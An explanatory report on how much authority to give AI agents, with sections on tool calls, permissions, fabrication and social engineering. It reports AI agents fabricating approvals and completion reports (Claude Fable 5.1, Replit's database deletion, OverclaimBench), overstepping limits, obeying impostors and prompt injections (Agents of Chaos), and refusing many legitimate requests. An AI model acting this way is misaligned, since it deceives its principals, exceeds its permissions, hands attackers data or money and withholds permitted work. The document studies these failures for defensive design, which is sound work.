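# How much authority to give AI agents that can fabricate and be deceived

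## What it means to give an AI agent authority

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal over several steps, choosing actions and carrying them out with connected tools. A language model on its own produces text, but one connected to a shop's order system and payment service can look up a parcel, write to the customer and issue a refund. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for, and the agent's authority is what the principal has permitted it to do. Companies now use agents in customer service, software development and office administration, and each company must decide how much authority to give a system that can invent facts and be deceived by outsiders.

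The word "agent" has no agreed definition, as IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's infocomm and media regulator, acknowledges. The framework instead lists common features: some independent planning, decision-making and action over multiple steps towards a goal that a user sets. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf" and excludes simple chatbots, in which the model does not control the course of the work. In *Reckoning with AI Agents*, an account of a 2025 symposium at Oxford, Simon, Ross Arguedas and Eggert say that generative AI creates content, while agents act in the world. They also record an older and much wider usage, under which even a thermostat counts as a very simple agent. For questions of authority, the exact definition matters less than the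 point at which output becomes action. An agent that misreads a refund policy may pay out money instead of just giving the customer a wrong answer, as a chatbot would.

### How a model's output becomes an action

The model never touches the payment system itself. *How tool use works*, part of Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models, states, "The model never runs anything on its own." It describes a contract between the model and the application in which the developer specifies which operations are available and what inputs they take, and the model decides when to request one.

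A customer-service agent at an online shop might be able to read orders, draft replies and issue refunds. Suppose a customer writes that a parcel has not arrived. The shop's software sends the message to the model, together with a description of each tool. The model responds with a tool call, a structured request that names the tool for reading orders and gives the order number. The software runs the lookup, adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. The result shows that the courier lost the parcel, so the model produces a second tool call for a refund of $40. The software passes this request to the payment service and returns the confirmation to the model, which then writes to the customer. The loop ends when the model responds without requesting another tool. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same exchange for that company's models and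 gives refunds for lost orders as an example of a tool.

A tool call is only text until the software acts on it, and the software can run the request, alter it or refuse it. The developer also decides how much of the request the model writes. OpenAI advises developers not to have the model supply values that their code already has. For example, a refund tool can take no inputs, with the code filling in the order number. A model with that tool can still issue a refund it shouldn't, but it cannot send the money to a different order. Computer-use agents are at the other extreme, because their main tool is a whole computer and browser. IMDA notes that such an agent can take any action that a person could take with the same equipment, without anyone having defined a tool for it. Results also come back to the model as text, and the model has no information about what happened in the payment system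 beyond what the software returns.

The payment service checks a credential, which is a key, token or login that the software presents. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) defines a permission as one operation on one resource, such as reading the orders database. A grant is the decision that confers permissions, and a credential is what allows its holder to use them. An agent can get credentials in two ways. A user may delegate their own access, so that the agent acts as that user, or an organisation may issue access to an identity that belongs to the agent alone.

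The first kind of delegation can give an agent far more authority than its task requires. Parkinson and colleagues give the example of a coding assistant connected to GitHub, a service that stores software projects in repositories. With one common type of token, the assistant can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository the user can access. Summarising one repository's open issues requires only two tools, both read-only.

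### Capability, authority and autonomy

Capability is what an agent can do, which depends on the model's skill and on how far its tools and credentials reach. Authority is what the principal has permitted it to do. Autonomy is how far it acts without a person deciding or approving each step. If the shop's payment credential has no ceiling, the agent is capable of refunding any amount. If the shop permits refunds of up to $100 but requires the agent to ask a member of staff before refunding more than $50, its authority extends to $100 and its autonomy to $50.

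| Refund | Is the agent able to issue it? | Does it have permission? | Does a person decide first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 | Yes | Yes | No |
| $80 | Yes | Yes | Yes, the agent asks for approval |
| $400 | Yes | No | Yes, staff take over the case |

The $80 refund and the $400 refund both go to a member of staff, but for different reasons. The agent has the authority to pay the $80 refund but not the autonomy to do so alone. It has no authority to pay the $400 refund, so that decision belongs to somebody else. If the agent requests the $400 payment anyway, it goes through, because the credential allows it and the $100 limit exists only in the shop's instructions.

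The shop can also move authority and autonomy in opposite directions. It could raise the limit to $500 but require approval for every refund, or cut it to $20 and require none. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue that autonomy is a design decision developers can make separately from capability. A highly capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, while a limited one can run unattended on a simple task. They define five levels by the user's role, from operator, who directs the work, to observer. The World Economic Forum (2025) also treats authority as a design choice, and describes a robot vacuum cleaner as having low authority and medium autonomy.

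Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, apply a similar separation inside ExxonMobil. They compare it to an employee who is fully able to do a task but must still get approval first. One of the company's systems finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. Its developers judged it capable of running the whole process towards a goal unsupervised, but the company deployed it under human supervision because an unsupervised repair job can corrupt other data downstream. A second system, which helps engineers interpret oil-field reports, is capable of carrying out tasks but is only allowed to give advice. These cases show that a firm can give a system less permission than its capability would allow, but the paper reports no error rates for either system, so it is unclear whether the company chose the right levels.

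The literature does not use terms consistently. Zheng and colleagues use a single scale of "allowed autonomy", on which the scope of an agent's work widens as supervision decreases. IMDA separates scope from supervision, but it glosses "action-space", its term for the range of actions open to an agent, as "authority, capabilities", as if these were the same thing. They are the same when software enforces every permission, since the agent can then do only what it is permitted to do. In the refund example they differ, because the agent can pay out more than it is authorized to, limited only by the balance of the shop's account.

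*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) finds no standard way of classifying or measuring degrees of autonomy, and *Defining AI Agents* (2026) observes that most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks. A high score on such a benchmark is evidence that an agent can do a task, but it doesn't settle whether anyone should let the agent do it alone.

### The dimensions of a bound

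"Up to $100" doesn't fully describe what the shop has permitted, because it leaves out, for example, how many refunds the agent may issue in an afternoon.

The most basic limit on an agent's authority is which actions it may take. For example, an agent that can read a database but not write to it cannot damage the data. Cloud platforms divide actions more finely than read and write. Parkinson and colleagues cite Amazon's classification, which separates listing, reading, tagging, writing and managing permissions. Managing permissions deserves its own class because an agent that can change permissions could expand its own authority.

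A principal can also restrict which resources the agent may act on. The refund agent might have access to all orders, or only to the order the current customer is asking about. Limits on actions and limits on resources have to be considered together, because some permissions are harmless alone but dangerous in combination. For example, an agent that can read customer records and send email outside the company could email those records to outsiders.

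An operator can limit the money an AI agent handles per action, per customer or per period. With a limit of $100 per refund and no daily limit, 300 refunds could total up to $30,000. Software can issue that many refunds quickly, so a per-action limit is a weaker guide to total exposure for an agent than for a clerk.

A permission can also expire. Parkinson and colleagues propose that agents hold a small baseline of authority and lease anything further, returning to the baseline when the lease ends. The shop might allow refunds of up to $200 for one weekend, to clear a backlog after a courier strike. Without an end date, the higher limit would stay in place after the backlog was cleared.

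An agent's authority also depends on whose instructions it should follow. In the refund example, the shop is the principal, but the customer is the one typing. Feng and colleagues define an agent's user as whoever issues the initial request, so the customer is the user. The customer can ask for a refund within the shop's policy but has no right to set that policy or raise the refund limit. The agent may also read a courier's tracking page while checking the claim, but it should not take instructions from that page. Yet the model receives the customer's messages, the tracking page and the shop's own instructions all as text.

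Finally, a principal can confine an agent to actions that somebody can undo. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) contrasts drafting an email with sending one to an outside party. Zheng and colleagues contrast a change to stored source code, which a programmer can reverse, with a control command to an industrial chemical process. Reversibility also depends on what follows from an action. IMDA points out that a change to a record becomes hard to reverse once it triggers an obligation such as a contract or a sale. A refund falls between reversible and irreversible, because the shop can ask for its money back but may depend on the customer to return it.

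### The trade-off

Each permission that a principal grants an agent makes the agent more useful but also determines how much could be lost. Participants in the symposium that Simon and colleagues describe said that much of an agent's usefulness comes from its autonomy, and that rigidly requiring human involvement often defeats the purpose of having an agent.

Suppose the shop receives 1,000 refund requests a month, of which 700 are for $50 or less, 200 for between $50 and $100, and 100 for more. Under the limits above, the agent settles 700 alone, and staff approve or reject 200 and handle the last 100 themselves. Dropping the approval step would save staff 200 decisions a month, but nobody would see a mistaken refund of $80 or $90 before the money leaves. Raising the limit to $500 would relieve staff of most of the remaining cases but make the largest single mistake five times as expensive.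 If the agent could not issue refunds at all, it could still read orders and draft replies, but staff would have to make all 1,000 decisions.

IMDA treats risk as a function of likelihood and impact. It lists the scope of an agent's actions, its access to sensitive data and the reversibility of its actions under impact, and its level of autonomy under likelihood. On this reading, a limit on authority mainly makes mistakes smaller, while an approval step mainly makes them less frequent. The limit has this effect only if it is enforced. As long as the shop's credential has no ceiling, the shop could lose as much on one refund as the payment service will pay, even though it intends a limit of $100.

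A case study in IMDA's framework describes how Dayos, a software company based in Singapore, gave an agent different levels of authority over internal IT requests. Dayos sorted the requests by how severe an error would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether human review was realistic. The agent handles about 60% of tickets, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30%, it diagnoses the fault and proposes a fix, which an engineer must approve. It does not touch the remaining 10%, which include security changes. Dayos reports that replacing its old ticketing system saved $121,000 a year in licence fees, but the case study gives no figure for errors, so readers can't weigh the saving against them.

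An ordinary refund program pays when an order meets conditions that a programmer wrote down. An AI agent may instead fabricate a reason to pay, such as a manager's approval, by stating it as fact without any basis. Outsiders can also use social engineering to make the agent misuse its authority, through false claims, pressure or appeals to sympathy. People who would gain from a refund can therefore argue with the system that decides whether to pay it.

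## How agents invent facts, approvals and results

An AI agent's false statement is a fabrication if it has no basis. For example, the shop's agent fabricates if it tells a customer that her refund has gone through when it never requested the refund. If the payment service confirmed the refund but the bank later rejected the transfer, the same statement is an honest error, because the agent relied on evidence that turned out to be wrong. An agent that quotes a 30-day refund window after the shop has cut it to 14 days has out-of-date knowledge. A lie requires the speaker to believe that a statement is false and to intend someone else to believe it.

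Because fabrication doesn't depend on intent, it is easier to measure than lying. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, compare an agent's final report with the record of what it did. There is some evidence about intent, however. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, describes a session in which an early snapshot of the model could not run code but reported that one of its two strategies for a computer game had won decisively in its test runs. Anthropic used a tool to translate the model's internal activity into words, and the translation described the results as invented. Some fabrications may therefore be closer to lies than to mistakes, although the translation is also a model's output and could be wrong.

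### What fabrication does to delegated work

An agent can act on a fact it has invented. While monitoring its staff's use of Fable 5.1, Anthropic found a few cases in which the model replaced the web address of an internal resource with a similar one under the wrong top-level domain (the last part of a domain name, such as ".com"). An outsider could own such an address, so data an agent sends there might leave the company.

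People outside the organisation may rely on commitments that an agent invents. The shop's agent might promise a free replacement that the shop doesn't offer, and staff would then have to honour the promise or disappoint the customer. Claudius, an agent that ran a small shop at Anthropic, told customers to pay into an account that did not exist and described a meeting that never took place.

An invented approval can defeat a limit on an agent's authority, because the agent may treat it as permission. Anthropic reports a case in which a software check required the user's explicit approval before a deletion, and Fable 5.1 satisfied the check with a quotation it attributed to the user. Anthropic mentions an approval message from the user, but the user never wrote the quoted words. In another case, the model had to count consecutive alerts that no human had answered. It claimed that a user, whose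 name it had made up, had congratulated it, and it reset the counter. Anthropic says each kind of case made up less than 0.01% of the activity it monitored.

A false completion report hides unfinished work. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) gives the example of an airline agent that tells a customer it has refunded $686 to her card when the database contains no such refund. A crash or refusal would alert somebody, but the customer believes the airline has solved her problem. Agents in the study *Agents of Chaos* also reported tasks as done when the system's state showed otherwise.

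### Why models fabricate

A plausible falsehood produced by a model is usually called a "hallucination". In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that training and scoring reward guessing over admitting ignorance. They asked one model for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

The first part of their argument concerns pretraining, in which a model learns the patterns of a large body of text. Spelling follows patterns, but birthdays do not, so a model that has seen a birthday only once has little to help it tell the right date from 364 wrong ones. Kalai and colleagues make this precise by comparing two tasks: producing valid statements, and sorting statements into valid and invalid ones. They prove that

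error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

where the error rate is the share of the model's statements that are false, and the misclassification rate is how often the same model, used as a classifier, sorts statements wrongly. |V|/|E| is the ratio of valid statements to plausible false ones, and δ measures how poorly the model's probabilities are calibrated. Both are small in the birthday case, so a model that can't recognise the right date must often produce a wrong one. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Kalai and Vempala had derived this bound in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), without allowing for prompts or for the answer "I don't know".

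Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore scores 0.1 points on average, while admitting ignorance scores zero. If a wrong answer lost a point, the same guess would average −0.8 points, and guessing would score better than admitting ignorance only if the chance of being right were above 50%. Developers who train models to do well on these benchmarks encourage them to guess, just as exams with no penalty for wrong answers encourage students to guess.

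This explains invented birthdays better than false completion reports, because an agent's context already contains the record of what it did. Smyth and colleagues suggest a related cause. Doing the work and reporting it go together on an easy task, but a long or tedious task takes much more effort to do than to claim as done, and a grader that sees only the final report may reward a false claim as much as finished work. They did not test this explanation, but they note that OpenAI attributed false claims by o3, one of its earlier models, to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful.

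Agents have more chances to fabricate during long tasks. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so the software around it may replace the early part of a long session with a summary. If the summary omits a failed lookup, the model continues without that information. Tools can also fail without an error message, for example by returning an empty result, and the model may then make up a plausible value. Smyth and colleagues cite experiments in which Guo and colleagues gave agents broken tools or missing files, and agents concealed the problem and reported success. Lost context can't be the whole explanation, because Smyth and colleagues chose files for their own tests that fitted within every model's limit, and agents still claimed to have read files they had never opened.

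### How often agents misreport their work

Those tests form OverclaimBench, which asks agents to review a set of files, for instance to audit the security of a billing service. Smyth and colleagues ran 12 models 1,140 times in total and used the log of tool calls to check which files each agent had opened. They counted a file as read if the agent had seen a single line unique to it. Even so, agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of runs. The agent explicitly claimed a complete review in 52.8% of these incomplete runs, did not mention the gap in 27.5%, and admitted it in the rest. Only the explicit claims, which occurred in 35.9% of all runs, are strictly fabrications.

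Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects researchers had planted in the files, while agents that had opened every file missed 32.4%. However, OverclaimBench has only five scenarios, and its designers made them demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce false claims. The rates therefore describe long, tedious reviews rather than agents' work in general.

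Advani's data, which are closer to the refund example, come from 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations by agents from eight model families. The benchmark checks the final state of the database, and agents failed in 1,730 conversations. In the airline and retail tasks, 45% to 48% of failures ended with a false claim of success, or about 10% of all conversations in those two settings. The share of failures that ended this way ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which tended in its written reasoning to infer that the action should have worked instead of checking whether it had. Advani identified false claims by matching phrases in the closing messages, and human reviewers agreed with the labels in 91.5% of a sample of 200.

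Anthropic reports much lower rates. It screened episodes from reinforcement learning, the training stage that rewards successful attempts, for final reports that contradicted what the model had done. On a shared set of tasks, the screen flagged 0.59% of episodes for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.18% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic designed the screen to catch only clear-cut cases, so it will miss others, and the tasks differ from those in OverclaimBench. The shop's agent settles 700 refunds a month on its own, so a rate of 0.18% would mean about one false report a month, and a rate of 10% about 70. Neither rate comes from a real shop, so the owner would have to measure the agent's own rate before relying on either.

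There is some evidence of improvement. In about 4,100 simulated sessions per model, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 made fewer false completion claims than its earlier models, although another Claude model did the judging. OpenAI reports that, across more than 54,000 simulated coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol, but that category covers more than false reports. Progress on factual questions is less clear. On AA-Omniscience, a test that subtracts wrong answers from right ones and lets models abstain, Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5. It gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score was about the same.

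The OverclaimBench results are less encouraging. When their reviews were incomplete, more capable models within the Claude and GPT families were about as likely to mislead as less capable ones. OpenAI had tried to correct o3's false claims by training on impossible tasks and rewarding admissions of failure. The GPT-5.6 models, released after that work, still claimed a complete review or failed to mention the gap in 93.6% of their incomplete runs.

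### The Replit database deletion

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was testing an agent from Replit, a platform for building software with AI. He had told it not to change any code without permission, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data* (2025). On July 18 he posted on X that the agent had deleted his entire database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the running system. Fortune (2025) reports that the deletion wiped out data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. The freeze evidently had not removed the agent's ability to change the database.

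According to SFist (2025), Lemkin said that the agent had also fabricated reports and user data, and had told him that recovery was impossible. This last claim could have made the loss permanent. The Stack notes that he seems to have believed it at first, even though Replit's documentation described a rollback feature that also reverses database changes. The software engineer Vanlightly writes that Lemkin eventually ran the rollback against the agent's advice and recovered his data.

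These accounts rest largely on Lemkin's posts and screenshots. In chat logs that Tom's Hardware quotes, the agent wrote that it had "panicked" and had run commands without permission. This is weak evidence of why the agent acted, though many reports treated it as a confession. The agent wrote it afterwards, under questioning, and had already been wrong about the rollback. Lemkin could confirm the deletion by checking the database, but he had no similar way to check the agent's explanation for it.

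### How small rates add up

Even a low rate of fabrication matters when a task has many steps. If an agent has a 1% chance of fabricating at each step, independent of the other steps, the probability that it fabricates at least once in 50 steps is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%.

| Fabrication rate per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 18% |
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 87% |
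| 5% | 40% | 92% | Over 99.9% |

Steps in a real task are unlikely to be independent. One invention often leads to others, an effect known as "snowballing" that Kalai and colleagues mention. If the agent invents an order number, for example, it may go on to invent the order's contents and delivery date. With the same average of 1% per step, only 5% of tasks could then contain fabrications, rather than 39%, but each of those tasks would contain ten and be badly wrong.

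The true figure could also be higher than 39%. An agent that corrects itself after one fabrication may be less likely to produce another, which would spread the same number of fabrications over more tasks and raise the figure to at most 50%. The rate may also rise during a task as the context fills up and tool failures accumulate. If it is 1% for the first 25 steps and 3% for the next 25, the probability of at least one fabrication is about 64%. A rate measured on short tasks may therefore understate the risk in long ones. Some fabrications do no harm, however, because a later tool result contradicts them and the agent corrects itself.

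An agent that can misreport its own work cannot be the only source of evidence about that work. The shop should count refunds from the payment service's records rather than from the agent's messages. Asking a second model to read the conversation may not help much, because it sees the same confident claims. Advani tested five models as judges, and the best of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, caught only 13% of false successes when it flagged the most suspicious 10% of conversations. Random selection would have caught about 10%. Newer judges may do better. False successes were rarest in telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the system directly. They made up only 3% of failures there, though Advani cautions that a single setting can't establish the cause.

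Approvals also need a separate record. The shop requires a staff member to approve any refund above $50, but if the payment software relies on the agent to report that approval, the agent can release the money by inventing one.

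## How outsiders talk agents into misusing their authority

If a shop's AI agent can issue refunds, an outsider may be able to take the shop's money through social engineering, such as giving the agent a false reason to pay, without breaking into the payment service. *SEA* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026) tests agents against attackers who can send them messages but cannot alter their instructions or the results their tools return. It counts an attack as successful only if the agent itself makes a tool call that loses money or leaks sensitive information.

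In prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in content that the agent reads, such as an email or web page. For example, a courier's tracking page might contain hidden text telling a refund agent to refund a different order. Jailbreaking means getting a model to break its developer's rules, for example by persuading it to explain how to make a weapon. A jailbreaker may want only the forbidden text, while someone deceiving a refund agent wants to use its permissions.

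Prompt injection and social engineering overlap. For example, an injected instruction that falsely claims a manager's approval is both. A customer who lies about a missing parcel is using social engineering but not prompt injection, because customers are entitled to make claims and the agent is supposed to consider them.

### The types of pretext

A pretext is a false story that makes a request seem legitimate. An outsider may use a false identity, posing as someone the agent serves or trusts, such as its owner or a colleague. An outsider may also claim false authority by citing a permission or rule that does not exist, without posing as anyone in particular. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025), which applies principles of human persuasion to agents that use websites, includes a fake policy notice as an example of false authority.

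Outsiders can claim that a request is urgent, which gives the agent a reason not to check it. They can also appeal to sympathy, using hardship or guilt about something the agent has done. Customers have used such appeals to get discounts from Claudius, the agent that ran a shop at Anthropic. Outsiders can also create a false impression that other people have already agreed, for instance by having an accomplice confirm the story.

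Attackers usually combine pretexts. In tests by He and colleagues, a language model playing the scammer might start with a request for ¥50 and work up to more than ¥3,000. Agents often judged each request separately and did not notice the growing total.

*When Bots Take the Bait* (2026) reports that posing as a trusted organisation worked in 85% of attacks on one web agent, and that forged steps that fitted the agent's existing task worked in 79% of attacks on another. Because the figures come from different agents, they do not show which pretext works better.

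### The confused deputy

Hardy (1988), in *The Confused Deputy*, describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can execute, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept a file of usage statistics in a system directory, so Tymshare had given it permission to write to that directory. The company's billing records were in the same place. The records were lost in three steps:

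1. A user ran the compiler and named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output.
2. The compiler asked the operating system to open that file for writing.
3. The operating system checked the compiler's permission, found that it covered the directory, and let the compiler overwrite the billing records.

The user had no right to change the billing file, and the compiler ran as its programmers had written it. Hardy's explanation is that the compiler held authority from two sources, the user and Tymshare, and could not indicate which one it was using for a given request. His solution was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and carries permission to write to it. The compiler would write debugging output only through a capability supplied by the user, who had none for the billing file.

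A customer cannot instruct the payment service, but a refund agent can, and the service checks the agent's credential rather than whether the customer is entitled to a refund. How much someone can gain by deceiving the agent therefore depends on the agent's permissions.

Programmers could fix the compiler's confusion by making it specify whose authority it was using. But in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (UK National Cyber Security Centre, December 2025), David C argues that language models are "inherently confusable". A model predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, with no built-in boundary between instructions and data. He advises developers to plan for the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools.

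### Agents of Chaos

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes how twenty AI researchers spent two weeks in February 2026 trying to make six agents fail. The agents ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to messaging services, memory and tools. Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn used the model Kimi K2.5, while Doug and Mira used Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own virtual machine and could communicate by email and on Discord, a chat service. The agents could run commands without restriction and rewrite their own operating instructions.

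OpenClaw's security guidance advises against giving untrusted people direct access to an agent. The researchers did not follow it, so their results describe agents with a lot of authority and few hard limits. Not all of the paper's eleven case studies involve deception. In one that doesn't, Kimi's provider cut off answers on politically sensitive topics, and in another, Doug helped Mira download research papers.

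**Some agents obeyed people who were not their owners.** Doug and Mira carried out most of the file operations requested by a researcher who was not their owner and gave no clear reason. After another researcher accused Ash of a privacy breach and said time was running out, Ash gave him a list of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with him, and then the text of nine of them. Outsiders could also use up the owners' resources. One email server stopped working after a researcher sent ten large attachments, and Ash and Flux exchanged messages for about an hour because a researcher had told them to keep replying to each other.

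**Disclosure of private data.** Researchers planted a Social Security number, bank details and medical information in the mailbox that Jarvis managed for a fictional owner. Jarvis refused a direct request for the Social Security number but disclosed everything when asked for the whole email. It apparently treated the number as sensitive but not the email that contained it.

**Impersonation of the owner.** Ash detected an impostor using its owner's name in a channel where it could compare account identifiers. In a new private channel, it had no record of the earlier attempt and accepted the same false identity. It then deleted its memory and configuration files and gave the impostor administrative access. After the two-week period, a researcher again posed as the owner, and Ash sent a defamatory warning about an invented emergency to its entire mailing list.

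The agent Ash had published the names of six researchers without their consent. One of them complained and rejected each remedy as insufficient. Under this pressure, Ash removed names from its memory, agreed to leave the server and stopped answering other people. Checking the facts of the original complaint would not have protected Ash, because the complaint was true. In another case, a researcher persuaded Ash to follow a set of rules stored in a document that he could edit. Ash at first refused about half of the instructions he planted there, but followed each of those after he reworded it. It removed people from the server and, without prompting, shared the document with another agent.

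**False completion reports.** A researcher asked Ash to delete an email containing a secret, but Ash had no tool for deleting emails. With her approval, it reset its local email software, which cut off its own access to email, and reported that the secret was gone. The owner found the email still in the mailbox on the provider's website.

### The attempts that failed

Shapira and colleagues also describe five attempts that agents resisted, at least in part. One agent refused to broadcast malicious instructions to other agents, even when a researcher disguised them as encoded text or put them in an image. It also rejected more than 14 variations of a message that claimed system-level authority. Ash refused to forge an email's sender despite flattery and assurances that nobody would be harmed. Jarvis, which had disclosed private emails, refused to alter the stored copies, even though the researcher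 pointed out that it was technically able to.

In another test, a researcher emailed Doug and Mira, claiming to be their real owner and saying that an impostor had taken over his accounts. Both agents correctly recognised this as social engineering and refused to cooperate. They then asked the owner's Discord account to confirm his identity, although the email said that account had been stolen. A real thief could have given the same confirmation, and a real owner who had lost his accounts could not have convinced them. The agents also treated each other's agreement as further evidence, even though both relied on the same account.

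Doug also refused the researcher's request to move a file. It warned Mira, which had complied with her, that she was testing their access. Mira said it would stop complying. The researchers found no lasting record of this policy in Mira's memory files, so Mira might not have applied it in a later session.

The refusals mostly involved requests that looked harmful, such as forging an email, while agents often complied when a request looked like routine help. The study cannot show how often either happens, because the researchers were looking for single counterexamples. One disclosure, for instance, disproves a claim that an agent never reveals private data. Eleven case studies and five failed attempts do not imply a 69% success rate, because the researchers did not record every failure. Several researchers tried to impersonate the owner before one succeeded. Ash, which ran on Kimi, suffered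 many of the worst breaches, but we can't rank the two models from these cases because researchers did not try the same attacks on every agent.

### How often attacks succeed

Competitions and benchmarks record the number of attempted attacks. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. An attempt succeeded only if the agent took a harmful action and, in most scenarios, also hid it from the user in its final reply. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier competition in which almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models.

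OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) gives a rate for a single attack on ChatGPT that outside researchers reported in 2025. The attack was an email that tried to obtain an employee's personal details by combining a plausible work matter with a false claim of authorisation. A study by He and colleagues instead measured whole conversations, on 320 tasks in Chinese and English.

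| Source | What counts as one attempt | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* | One try by a participant | About 3.4% across all models |
| Dziemian and colleagues | One injected text, tried on one model | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.5) to 8.5% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| He and colleagues, Chinese tasks | One conversation with a scammer | 16.9% (GPT-6) to 84.3% (Qwen3-8B) |
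| He and colleagues, English tasks | One conversation with a scammer | 38.8% to 94.4%, without GPT-6 |
| OpenAI | One known attack, tested with one user request | 50% |

Much of the variation comes from what each source counts. Competition participants could experiment freely and submitted only 67,634 of their attempts to Dziemian and colleagues for judging. About 13% of those submissions succeeded, compared with 3.2% of all attempts. OpenAI, by contrast, tested an attack that researchers already knew could work. Attack success rates can also vary widely for the same model. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest rate in the competition, but more than three in ten targeted attacks succeeded against it in Anthropic tests cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved*.

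A low success rate per attempt offers little protection against someone who can keep trying. On a set of attacks from the 2025 competition, models broke the rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios after one attempt, and most models broke them in nearly all scenarios after ten. Dziemian and colleagues consider the rates from their own competition an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because participants could see the agent's conversation and knew which action to aim for. Their competition did not include longer conversations, in which an attacker, such as a customer talking to a refund agent, can adapt to the agent's replies.

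Old tests can also make an agent look safer than it is. In *AgentPhishing* (Tan, Li and Zhao, 2026), six agents caught every phishing email taken from public collections. The researchers then used the agents' responses to improve the attacks. Qwen3.7-Plus's score, which combines missed attacks, compliance and wrong classifications on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.12 with unimproved synthetic emails to 0.95 with improved ones. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash changed comparatively little. GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20 often failed to recognise the improved emails but did what they asked less often, so an agent that misses an attack does not always obey it. The benchmark scores the agent's chosen action and draft reply but does not carry them out.

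A low scam success rate can also hide poor judgement. GPT-5.4 fell for 18.1% of the Chinese scams that He and colleagues tested, but it also refused 45% of legitimate requests in a separate test. Adding a safety instruction cut successful scams to 0.6% but raised refusals of legitimate requests to 55%. The tested models had tools for checking suspicious claims, but each checked fewer than a third of them. Some models claimed to have called the police when they had not, so an agent may resist a scam and still give a false account of what it did.

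These figures do not show whether agents are easier to deceive than people. Companies that test their staff typically send everyone a phishing email and count the clicks, whereas these studies test agents against attackers who can retry or hold a long conversation. He et al. cite the US Federal Trade Commission's figure of $3.5 billion in reported losses to imposter scams in 2025. The losses show that people fall for false identities too, but they don't measure how often scams succeed, because they leave out failed attempts. A fair comparison would give employees and agents the same messages, permissions and means of checking a claim.

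### Is it the same problem that people have?

OpenAI says the most effective real-world prompt injections increasingly resemble social engineering. It compares agents to human customer-service workers, whose employers also have to limit the refunds they can give. OpenAI also considers recognising a sophisticated attack as hard as recognising a lie, and says the context needed to do so is often missing.

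The Decoder objects to a similar comparison that OpenAI made when it updated the agent in its Atlas browser. The article argues that scams exploit human weaknesses such as inattention and trust, whereas prompt injection works because models cannot reliably tell a user's instructions from an attacker's. Users can learn to recognise scams, but only the developer can fix this technical flaw. The article therefore accuses OpenAI of shifting responsibility to users, or at least of suggesting that it is acceptable for agents to be fooled because people are.

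David C's comparison with SQL injection, an older attack on databases, supports the technical part of this objection. Developers can prevent SQL injection by sending commands and data separately, so that the database never treats data as a command. No equivalent separation exists inside a language model. Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan point out in Schneier on Security's *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* that a restaurant worker would refuse to hand over the cash drawer if a customer slipped the demand into an order. They attribute models' overconfidence and eagerness to please to training choices, according to the Berkman Klein Center's summary of the essay (2026), but think that resisting prompt injection will require fundamental scientific advances.

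The two explanations fit different attacks. The technical explanation better fits instructions hidden in a courier's tracking page, because an employee who found them would be unlikely to mistake them for orders from the shop. But perfectly separating instructions from data would not protect an agent from a customer who lies about a parcel, because the lie is data that the agent has to assess. Results from He and colleagues also suggest two distinct weaknesses. Adding prompt injection to the scams raised their success rate against GPT-6 from 16.9% to 42.5%, but lowered it against Claude Opus 4.6 from 35.0% to 15.6%, perhaps because the injected text made the model more cautious.

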